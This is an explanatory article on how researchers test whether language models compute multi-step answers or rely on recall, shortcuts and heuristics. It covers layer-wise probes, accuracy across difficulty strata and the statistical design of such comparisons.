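# Testing whether language models compute answers or match patterns: layer-wise probes and accuracy by difficulty

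## What it means for a model to compute an answer

Large language models answer many questions that seem to need several steps of reasoning, but a correct answer is little evidence that the model carried out those steps. It may instead have repeated an answer from its training text or followed a rule of thumb that happens to work on questions of that kind. The difference matters most for untested questions, because a rule of thumb can fail on them without warning. Researchers distinguish these cases in two main ways. They compare accuracy on easy and hard versions of one task, and they train small classifiers, called probes, to read intermediate results from the model's internal states.

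Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single digits. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model used in much of this research, has 28 layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, and the updated vector is the hidden state for that position and layer. A hidden state can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces one token, which the model predicts from the final hidden state at the last position.

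A model that answers directly must produce the first token of its answer in one forward pass after reading the question, so any intermediate result has to be in its hidden states. A model that first writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in text) runs a new forward pass for each token and can use the tokens it has already written, so the text can also contain intermediate results.

### A two-step problem

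A small arithmetic task makes the question concrete. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models problems such as "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?". Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, uses the same family and writes it in general form:

b = d1 ± d2, then a = k ± b

Here d1, d2 and k are single digits, and the results b and a must be single digits too. In the example, b is 5 and a is 6. A step-by-step solution needs the intermediate value b to compute a. The equation for a comes first in the prompt, so the letter b appears before its value can be determined. The model can compute b at the token "3" at the earliest.

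The constraints allow only 1,210 such problems if we ignore the letters, and each value of b from 0 to 9 comes from exactly eleven expressions (5 is 2 + 3, 1 + 4, 9 − 4 and so on).

Probe results change a good deal when the model writes a chain of thought. Kudo and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B write "b = 5" before its answer. Their best probe for b was right about 50% of the time while the model was reading the question, and 100% of the time at its best point during the chain. The 50% accuracy might reflect a half-finished calculation, or only traces of the digits 2 and 3.

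### Four mechanisms

In early work, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether models recall answers memorised from their training text or go through a multi-step process. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) kept this distinction in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, which reports partly separate circuits for recall and reasoning. Their evidence is limited: they used 30 prompts of each kind, so the 15% loss of recall from disabling the recall circuit amounts to four or five questions. A larger problem with the distinction is that a model can also answer correctly in ways that are neither memory nor step-by-step work, so it is better to consider four candidate ways of reaching an answer.

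One way for a model to answer without computing is to recall a problem it has already seen. For example, it may have seen "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3" with the answer 6 and simply reproduce the 6. This is possible because there are only 1,210 problems, although the choice of letters multiplies the number of exact strings by 650. Experimenters who train their own models can reduce this risk by controlling which problems appear in training and testing. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, removed from their test set any problem whose opening calculations matched those of a training problem beyond the first step.

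A model can also use a single shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on some inputs without carrying out the steps the task defines. Lin and colleagues describe one that closely fits the running example. The model strings the numbers together with their signs and ignores the variables. For a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3, the string 1 + 2 + 3 gives 6, which is correct. Working from left to right, the model gets 3 and then 6, and never computes 5, the value of b. For a = 8 − b, b = 2 + 3, the string 8 − 2 + 3 gives 9, but the right answer is 3, because the minus sign should apply to the whole of b.

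A bag of heuristics is a large collection of narrow rules, each valid for some inputs, that together produce the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 226 − 68. One neuron (a single unit inside a layer) becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the operands or the result. Each slightly raises the score of 158, and their combined effect makes it the top-scoring token. The model can therefore produce the answer without any single rule that can subtract or any neuron that has stored this particular result.

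The last candidate is a general procedure that forms intermediate values. The model computes b, stores it in a hidden state, and combines it with k, whatever the digits are. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to a month, February, all within one forward pass.

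### Pattern matching, defined

"Pattern matching" usually serves as a loose name for everything except the general procedure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give it an exact meaning. Their basic case is a two-hop task with three input tokens and the output

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

The function f1 computes an intermediate value b from x1 and x2, and f2 combines b with x3. The running example has this form when its two operators are held fixed, with d1 and d2 as x1 and x2, and k as x3.

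Now imagine a learner that sees only inputs and outputs. It can notice that two fragments of input always behave alike. Let D be the set of training inputs and I a set of positions in the input. Two fragments u and u′ are functionally m-equivalent at I when both of these conditions hold:

- D contains at least m distinct pairs of inputs that have u and u′ at the positions I and match everywhere else.
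- In every such pair, both inputs have the same output.

(The paper writes k for m, but in the running example k stands for a digit.) Two inputs are linked if they differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The m-coverage of D is the set of all inputs that a chain of these links connects to some training input. Pattern matching is generalisation within the m-coverage.

Suppose the training data contain a = 1 + b with b = 2 + 3, and a = 1 + b with b = 1 + 4, both with the answer 6. "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" then share one context, which is enough to make them equivalent for m = 1. If the data also contain a = 4 + b with b = 2 + 3 and the answer 9, a learner can answer a = 4 + b with b = 1 + 4 by substitution, without being able to add. If "0 + 5" never appears in training, no series of substitutions leads to a problem that contains it, so a learner that relies only on substitution has to guess.

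Chang and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch. They replaced arithmetic with random lookup tables over 50 tokens so that the models couldn't use the regularities of addition. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at about one in fifty no matter how long the models trained. Within the coverage, the models learned sooner when more shared contexts supported an equivalence.

They also found that, within the coverage, inputs with the same b had more similar hidden states than inputs with different b. The gap in average similarity was 0.28 where few contexts supported the equivalence, 0.50 where many did, and 0.00 outside the coverage. So a model can match patterns in the exact sense and still form something that looks like an intermediate value, although the two are usually treated as alternatives.

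The reverse also happens in a variant of the task where x2 feeds into f2 directly as well as through f1. In this variant, two fragments with the same b are interchangeable only if they also share x2. After very long training, one model reached 96% accuracy on it, but the model's states grouped by b and x2 together and hardly at all by b alone. The running example avoids this complication as long as k is chosen independently of d1 and d2.

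Success outside the coverage also does not establish that a model has learned a general procedure. Chang and colleagues name two other ways a learner can succeed there. It can exploit a property of a function, such as the fact that 5 + 0 equals 0 + 5, or it can reuse one operation at several steps. The number-stringing shortcut exploits properties of addition in this way, and it would work on digits the model had never seen together. In practice, the coverage is also hard to compute because doing so requires the training data, which developers of large models rarely publish.

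### Where the boundary stays disputed

A bag of heuristics with enough rules would answer all 1,210 problems, and its answers alone could not distinguish it from a procedure. Studies of closely related models reach different conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that several models, including Llama3-8B, do arithmetic with neither a robust algorithm nor memory. Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* finds sums of digits and signs of a carry in the middle layers of the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B, which resembles the method children learn at school. Goodfire describes a general-purpose addition module in the successor to Llama3-8B. These findings come from different tasks and may all be true. An addition module could consist of many neurons, each of which looks like a narrow rule when a researcher examines it alone.

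One can try to settle the matter by saying exactly what it is to carry out a procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a causal test. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω match each change i to the network with a change to the algorithm. The core condition is

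τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every change i that the matching covers. In words: change the network, run it and translate the outcome, and the result is what the algorithm gives after the matching change. In the running example, replacing whatever encodes b = 5 with whatever encodes b = 3 should turn the answer to a = 1 + b from 6 into 4.

The definition is too permissive unless the translation τ is restricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that if τ may be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network. In their experiments, they obtained near-perfect matches even in networks with random, untrained weights. Many researchers therefore allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition but argue that a match is a good explanation only if it predicts what the system does on new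 inputs. That seems the right standard here, and it makes the boundary a matter of degree. The more inputs a single internal b serves, whichever of the eleven expressions produced it, the better the word "procedure" fits.

### Why correct answers leave the mechanism open

Geiger and colleagues also give an example of two circuits that behave identically but compute the answer differently. The task is to decide whether two pairs of binary inputs are alike, meaning that the values are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One circuit checks each pair for equality and compares the results. The other checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so no part of it represents whether the second pair is equal. The circuits agree on all sixteen possible inputs, so even exhaustive testing of their behaviour cannot tell them apart, and researchers can observe a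 language model's behaviour on only a sample of inputs.

Lin and colleagues produced the same situation in trained networks. They trained one small model on problems whose equations always came in the order of calculation, and another on problems with the equations shuffled. On three-step problems in which no equation subtracts a variable, both were right essentially every time, so they would have looked equal on a test made only of these problems. When two equations subtracted a variable, the model trained on shuffled problems fell to 35% accuracy with the equations in order, while the other stayed near 100%.

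### Two instruments and what they can reach

Researchers can measure accuracy on any model that accepts questions, including one that a company offers only through a paid interface. A probe needs the model's hidden states, so researchers outside the companies mostly probe open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kudo and colleagues probed nine of these, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on two closed models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but could examine the internals of only the small models they had trained, so their claim that the closed models also rely on shortcuts is based only on those models' behaviour.

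For direct answers to the running example, the four mechanisms predict the following.

| Mechanism | Accuracy | Readability of b |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a seen item | High on problems from the training text, near guessing on the rest | None required |
| Single shortcut (stringing the numbers together) | High on a = k + b; wrong on a = k − b unless d2 is 0 | None required |
| Bag of heuristics | High where many rules overlap, patchy elsewhere | Partial: perhaps the range of b, or whether it is odd |
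| General procedure | High for all digits and both signs, apart from slips within a step | Full, in some layer, for every expression that gives b |

The right-hand column lists what each mechanism would itself put into the hidden states, but a probe can detect more or less than that. Merin changed single tokens in word problems and found that each one, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the last token of the prompt. A probe might therefore reconstruct b from traces of d1 and d2 even if the model never adds them. A probe can also miss information that is present. A standard probe mostly failed to read a digit copied from the question, although the digit was demonstrably present at the last token.

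## Easy and hard configurations, and the accuracy each mechanism predicts

A model that solves the running example by stringing the numbers together, without computing b, will answer 715 of the 1,210 problems correctly, or 59%. It gets all 605 problems of the form a = k + b right, but only 110 of the 605 (18%) of the form a = k − b. Scoring the two forms separately helps distinguish this model from one that carries out the steps but often slips, which could also score 59% overall.

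The accuracy test splits problems by difficulty. The problems come from a task generator, a program that writes them and works out their correct answers. Its parameters include the number of steps, the signs and the order of the equations, and one setting of all the parameters is a configuration. Problems of the same difficulty form a stratum. Researchers measure accuracy in each stratum and compare the pattern with what each mechanism would produce. This comparison works only if they know why the hard strata are hard.

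### What makes a configuration hard

Changing a parameter can add steps to the solution, make a shortcut give the wrong answer, or make the input longer or more unusual without changing the solution. Here is each change applied to one problem from the running example.

| Change | Problem | Correct answer | Answer from stringing the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2; a = ? | 8 | 8 |
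| One more step | c = a − 4, a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2; c = ? | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut fails | a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2; a = ? | 2 | 6 |
| Longer input | Read these equations with care. a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2; a = ? | 8 | 8 |
| Rarer input | ψ = 5 + ξ, ξ = 1 + 2; ψ = ? | 8 | 8 |

An item is congruent for a given shortcut if the shortcut gives the right answer, and incongruent if it gives a wrong one. The label therefore depends on the shortcut as well as the problem. For example, "a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2" is incongruent for number-stringing but congruent for the rule "repeat the last digit you read", which gives 2, the correct value of a.

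Changing one feature of a problem can easily change another by accident. Adding an irrelevant equation such as e = 7 − 3 lengthens the input, but it also breaks the shortcut of combining every number in the prompt, which would then give 12 instead of 8. Adding steps also lengthens the input. One remedy is to pad the shorter problems with neutral text until all strata have the same length.

Extra length can lower accuracy on its own, even for people. Asami and Sugawara (2024), in *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, showed 304 English speakers sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy", either alone or joined to one or two unrelated clauses, and then asked a yes/no question about the original sentence. Accuracy fell from 92.8% for the sentence alone to 86.2% with one extra clause and 80.9% with two. The fall came from questions whose correct answer was "no". Asami and Sugawara suggest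 that people under load parsed less carefully and tended to say "yes" when the question reused the words of the sentence. If that is right, added length can change how a reader reaches an answer even when it doesn't change the solution.

The order of the equations does not neatly fit any of the three descriptions. Reversing the order adds no steps and leaves the total of the string unchanged, but the order determines whether a model can compute each value as it reads.

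### The curve for a step-by-step procedure

Now take a model that really does carry out the steps. Let it perform each of n steps correctly with probability r, so that it gets through all of them with probability r^n. If it slips anywhere, assume that it ends up guessing. The accuracy that guessing alone would reach is the chance floor, g. Then

accuracy = r^n + (1 − r^n)g

For r = 0.97, the formula gives these values. A floor of 0.1 suits a one-digit answer, and 0.5 suits a yes/no question.

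| Steps (n) | All steps correct (r^n) | Accuracy with g = 0.1 | Accuracy with g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Half of the decline disappears when the question is yes/no, so raw accuracies from tasks with different floors are not comparable. Rearranging the formula removes the floor:

r^n = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

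If r is constant, the logarithm of the right-hand side falls linearly in n with slope ln r, so the prediction is easy to check on a graph.

The guessing assumption slightly overestimates accuracy for the running example. Each value of b leads to a different value of a, so an error in b makes the answer wrong unless a second error cancels it. At two steps, the accuracy would be closer to 0.94 than 0.95.

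Small differences in r produce large differences in success rate over many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps a model can complete before its success rate falls to s. Ignoring the floor, this is ln s / ln r. For a success rate of one half, it is about 23 steps when r is 0.97, 69 steps when r is 0.99 and 693 steps when r is 0.999. A steep fall in accuracy on long problems is therefore compatible with a good procedure.

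### Whether slips are independent

The formula assumes that r stays constant regardless of what has happened so far, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and then show that real models violate them.

In one experiment, each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn gave the model one word, and it had to reply with the running total, without a chain of thought. The task therefore required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

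Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversations went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the conversation had an effect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and the loss grew with the share of errors. In models with over 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect, but earlier errors still reduced accuracy.

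At least for models that answer directly, one error makes the next more likely, so the accuracy of a genuine procedure can fall faster than r^n. But for Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write a long chain of thought before each reply, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

A mixture of easy and hard problems has the opposite effect on the curve. Suppose r is 1 for half of the problems and 0.94 for the rest. The average is 0.97, but at 20 steps the model completes 65% of the problems, compared with 54% if r were 0.97 for every problem, because it never fails on the easy half. A curve above or below r^n is therefore weak evidence against the model using a procedure. In the experiment, the model wrote down its running total after every step, so the results do not establish whether slips inside a single forward pass depend on one another in the same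 way.

### The limit set by the number of layers

The number of layers also limits a model that answers directly. Each layer draws only on the layers before it, so steps that depend on each other must be computed in order through the layers. A 28-layer model that needed four layers per step could compute at most seven such steps. Its accuracy would decline gently up to seven steps and then drop to chance. A chain of thought removes this limit because each written token starts a new forward pass.

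In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues asked for the total of several words in one reply and found the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models could add more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with about a trillion. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, could add more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176.

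Addition does not have to happen in sequence, so six is not necessarily the layer limit. A network could look up all the values and add them at once, so in theory a fixed number of layers is enough for a list of any length. The researchers raised this objection themselves and repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, a task that in general probably does need more depth as the chain grows. Without a chain of thought, the models failed to multiply even two matrices. This does not show whether depth is what limits them, because multiplying two matrices takes only one product, not a long chain of dependent steps. The argument that a limit exists is sound, but these measurements do not show where it is.

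### What a shortcut predicts

If a model relies on a single shortcut, its accuracy is high on congruent items and low on incongruent ones, regardless of the number of steps n, as long as the shortcut still applies. Accuracy on incongruent items can even fall below chance, because the shortcut leads to one particular wrong answer, while a random guess would sometimes be right. If the model follows a procedure instead, congruent and incongruent items with the same n should be about equally hard. The accuracy gap between the two sets at a fixed n therefore helps distinguish the two mechanisms.

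Many models may combine the procedure with the shortcut. Suppose a model attempts the procedure and falls back on the shortcut whenever a step fails. Its accuracy on congruent items stays at 1, because the shortcut always gives the right answer there. On incongruent items the shortcut never helps, so accuracy is r^n. The gap is 1 − r^n, which for r = 0.97 grows from 6 percentage points at two steps to 46 at twenty. A gap that widens with difficulty therefore suggests that the model uses a procedure but falls back on a shortcut more often as items get harder.

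### Fixed and varied premise order

Lin and colleagues provide the clearest case with two small models, one trained on equations in the order of calculation and one on shuffled equations. Each problem is a chain of additions and subtractions in which every equation after the first uses the result of the one before it in the chain. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round to 0 after 22 and every number fits in one token. Both models use the 12-layer version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI design, and were trained on problems with one to five steps.

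The model trained on the fixed order reached 100% accuracy on new problems of these lengths. It also reached 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, though it had trained on neither length. Even at seven steps, the number of equations that subtracted a variable made little difference to accuracy.

The model trained on shuffled equations did much worse. Tested on equations in the order of calculation, it scored 100% at two steps, 87% at three, 57% at four, 43% at five and 23% at six. Taken alone, these figures look like an unreliable procedure. The picture changes when the number of subtracted variables is taken into account:

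| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

Accuracy hardly falls with length in the top row. Nearly all of the loss comes from problems that subtract at least one variable, and these become more common as problems get longer. Each equation after the first has a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable, so such problems make up 44% of the three-step set and 68% of the five-step set. A researcher who plotted accuracy against length alone would put down to extra steps what is largely a change in the share of incongruent items. (Each cell rests on 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little; the next section covers the statistics.)

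However, number-stringing does not fully explain the table. It would fail on almost every problem that subtracts a variable, but this model solved 83% of the three-step problems in which one equation does so. It also solved essentially every two-step problem, although a quarter of these subtract a variable. Perhaps it had learned the short combinations separately. The two-step version of the running example would not have exposed this model's shortcut, and a test needs at least three steps to do so.

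Rarity alone can't explain the difference between the two models. Only one in 256 five-step problems subtracts a variable in all four equations where that is possible, so both models were trained on equally few of them. The model trained on a fixed order still did well on them.

More training data reduced the failure. With 500,000 templates for five-step problems and a larger, pretrained GPT-2, accuracy rose to 92% on problems with three subtracted variables but only to 47% on those with four. A pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the smaller dataset, reached 40% on problems with four. Lin and colleagues regard this as the same failure in a milder form. A bag of heuristics would also produce roughly this pattern, because more data adds rules that cover more combinations, and the rarest combinations are covered last.

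Large commercial models followed a similar pattern. When GPT-4o had to answer three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. The order of the equations mattered much less. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. If all steps are about equally reliable, r^n can't produce that reversal for any value of r. Step-by-step computation could still produce it if subtracting a variable were a much harder step, with a reliability of about 0.55. This is one reason why a drop on hard items does not by itself identify the mechanism.

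### Plausible and implausible sentences

The same design works for language. In a sentence such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader can work out who did what from the grammar or from knowing that dogs chase cats. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built a test called CenterBench around this contrast. It has 360 sentences, each with one to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. Half of the sentences describe plausible events. The other half rotate the verbs by one place, so that in a sentence with a doctor, a police officer and a lawyer, the doctor patrols, the officer cross-examines and the lawyer diagnoses. These items are incongruent because a model that relies on familiar associations will tend to give the doctor an action that belongs to someone else in the sentence.

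The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models answered without thinking, their accuracy fell from about 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. Plausible and implausible sentences were about equally hard at the first two levels. A gap in accuracy between them appeared at the third level and exceeded 9 percentage points by the sixth.

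Accuracy differs widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. On the easiest questions, which ask who did what to whom, Claude scored 99% on plausible sentences and 95% on implausible ones at the first level. At the sixth level it scored 81% and 43%. This is close to the pattern predicted for a procedure that falls back on a shortcut, with accuracy staying fairly high where the shortcut works and falling sharply where it doesn't. Across all combinations of level and question type, the median gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 14.6 points for DeepSeek, 22.6 for Gemini and 26.8 for Claude.

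Plausibility did not always help. When the question asked what a character's involvement led to, the models did better on implausible sentences (20.4%) than on plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to a wrong consequence. If so, a plausible sentence can be congruent for one question and incongruent for another, so researchers need to label each question separately.

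CenterBench's plausible and implausible sentences share their grammar but not their nouns and verbs, which is a weakness. One plausible sentence is "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced"; an implausible one is "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". The second is misleading, but its word combinations are also rarer. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much models depend on familiarity, but it doesn't settle whether they fail because the associations are misleading or because the sentences are strange. A third set with invented verbs, unfamiliar but not misleading, would help to separate these explanations.

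Thinking greatly improved Claude's accuracy. On the easiest questions at the sixth level, accuracy rose to 95% on plausible sentences and 92% on implausible ones, leaving a gap of only three percentage points.

### Peaks at frequent items

Recall predicts high accuracy on items that appear often in the training text, however many steps they take to work out. This is hard to test because frequent problems also tend to be easy. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses a task whose hardest setting is the most common one. Models decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, for example, CAT becomes FDW.

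One can undo a shift of s by going back s places or forward 26 − s places, so each letter takes at least min(s, 26 − s) steps, and the hardest shift is 13. But 13 is by far the most common shift on the web, because internet forums use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. A perfect procedure would score 100% at every shift. A procedure with some chance of error at each step would be least accurate at 13, whereas accuracy from recall would peak there.

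GPT-4 showed signs of both mechanisms. It averaged 32% accuracy when its chain of thought decoded one letter at a time. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again towards 25, as one would expect from a procedure that makes occasional mistakes and can shift letters in either direction. But accuracy spiked sharply at 13. It was also higher when the hidden text was a common word such as "mariner" (70%) than when it was an unlikely string such as "xcbrouw" (26%).

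To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the odds of a correct answer from several factors at once. If P is the probability that GPT-4 answers correctly, it has the form

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1 × input probability + β2 × output probability + β3 × frequency of the shift + β4 × s + β5 × min(s, 26 − s)

The two probabilities are log probabilities from GPT-2, and each β is the weight of one factor. Every factor except the input probability had a clear effect. The analysis takes the frequency of each shift from a public web corpus because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text.

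GPT-4's written reasoning is evidence that recall plays a role. On common words with a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote at least one wrong letter but still gave the correct final answer in 55 of 100 cases. With a shift of 4, this happened in 34. On unlikely strings, the counts were 19 for a shift of 13 and 1 for a shift of 4. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 seems to have had a second way to reach the answer that did not depend on the letters it wrote.

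### Changing a problem without changing its difficulty

Researchers can also test for recall by comparing a model's accuracy on a problem it has seen with its accuracy on a close variant. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. A puzzle generator controls the number of people and the complexity of their statements.

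The researchers first tested 17 existing models. Excluding OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, the best accuracy was 70% with two people and 11% with eight. An answer counts only if it identifies everyone correctly, so the accuracy expected from guessing also falls, from 25% with two people to 0.4% with eight. Correcting for guessing reduces the 70% to 60%. If each person counts as one step, this gives r = 0.77 and predicts 13% for eight people, close to the observed 11%. But two data points are a very weak test, and extra people also make the puzzle longer and rarer.

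They then trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. For every puzzle they had variants of similar difficulty, for instance with one person's statement replaced so that the solution changed. Their memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those in altered form, its score is 0.45.

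Slips alone can also produce a positive score. A model with no memory of the puzzles that solves each one, original or altered, with probability p would score p(1 − p) on average. That can't exceed 0.25 when there is one variant per puzzle. The trained models scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, so slips are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models also did worse when the logic of a puzzle changed than when only its wording did. The exception was a change of wording that defined knights as the liars, where accuracy fell almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept associating knights with honesty.

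But the trained models had learned more than a list of answers. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, including larger ones. Stored answers could not have produced this improvement.

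## Statistical design of a comparison across strata

If a model answers 18 of 20 easy items and 14 of 20 hard ones correctly, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Testing more items would help determine whether the model does worse on hard items. A badly chosen set of items can also produce a gap between strata that is unrelated to how the model reaches its answers.

### Choosing the items

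The questions in a test stand in for a much larger population of possible questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes a model's score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's long-run average on that question and ε_i is the luck of a single attempt. With n independent questions, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

where σ_i² is the variance of the luck on question i. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between measured and true accuracy. Asking each question several times reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question remove a third of the variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds. New questions reduce both terms, so the unit of sampling is the question and not the attempt.

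When the answer is a single token, as in the running example, researchers can eliminate the randomness from sampling answers by scoring each item with the probability that the model assigns to the correct digit. Miller advises against setting the temperature (the randomness in choosing each token) to zero instead, because this rounds each item's score to 0 or 1, which in his example triples the variance between questions.

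Two items can look different and still be nearly the same question. "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3" and "x = 1 + y, y = 2 + 3" differ only in their letters, so a model that solves one will probably solve the other. If each template has m variants and the scores on them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Miller's clustered standard error handles this without assuming a single ρ:

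SE² = (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here c runs over clusters, i and j run over the items within a cluster, and s̄ is the average score. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.62 points with clustering and 0.86 without. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 items carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

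Researchers can match items across strata by building each hard item from an easy one. For example, changing one sign turns a = 5 + b, b = 1 + 2 into a = 5 − b, b = 1 + 2 and keeps the digits the same. This narrows the set of problems, because both answers must be single digits. Only 330 of the 605 additions meet this requirement, and b is 4 or less in all of them, so results from the matched set may not hold for larger values of b.

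Matching also reduces noise. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, matching halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, but his formula gives one half.)

The correct answers also need balancing, because sums tend to be large and differences small. Among the additions in the running example, 9 is the answer to 18% of problems and 0 to 2%. Among the subtractions, these shares are reversed. A model that always answered 9 would score 16 percentage points lower on subtractions than on additions. Using the same number of problems for each answer removes this effect, but it limits the additions to 110 distinct problems because only eleven have the answer 0.

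The same imbalance raises the chance floor from 10%, the accuracy of guessing uniformly among ten digits, to 18%, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Researchers can calculate the 18% floor from the answer key. They can also estimate how often a particular model guesses correctly by removing the numbers from the questions and counting how many of its answers still match the key.

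### How many items a stratum needs

With small strata, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly. For 18 correct answers out of 20 it gives 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval stays within the possible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, the usual interval contains that value in only 88% of 20-item tests, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. This is mainly because the model gets all 20 items right in 12% of tests, and the usual formula then gives a zero-width interval at 100%.

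At 90% accuracy, the Wilson interval is 83–94% with 100 items and 87–92% with 500. Lin and colleagues measured 83% accuracy on 100 three-step problems, which gives an interval of 74–89%.

### Comparing two drops

Nearly every model does worse on harder items, so a drop by itself is rarely the point of interest. The claim is usually that one model drops more than another, or that a model drops more in one condition than in another. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose two models produce these results, with 100 different items behind each percentage:

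| | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 10 points |

The drops differ by 10 points. The variance of that difference is the sum of p(1 − p)/n over all four cells, or 0.615/100, which gives a standard error of 7.8 points and a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 points.

A's drop is 20 ± 11 points and B's is 10 ± 11. The difference between the drops is compatible with zero, so the data do not show that hard items affect A but not B, even though only A's drop is clearly above zero.

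Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. With 100 items per cell, the power to detect this 10-point interaction is only about 25%. For the conventional 80%, each cell needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.615 / 0.10² ≈ 480 items

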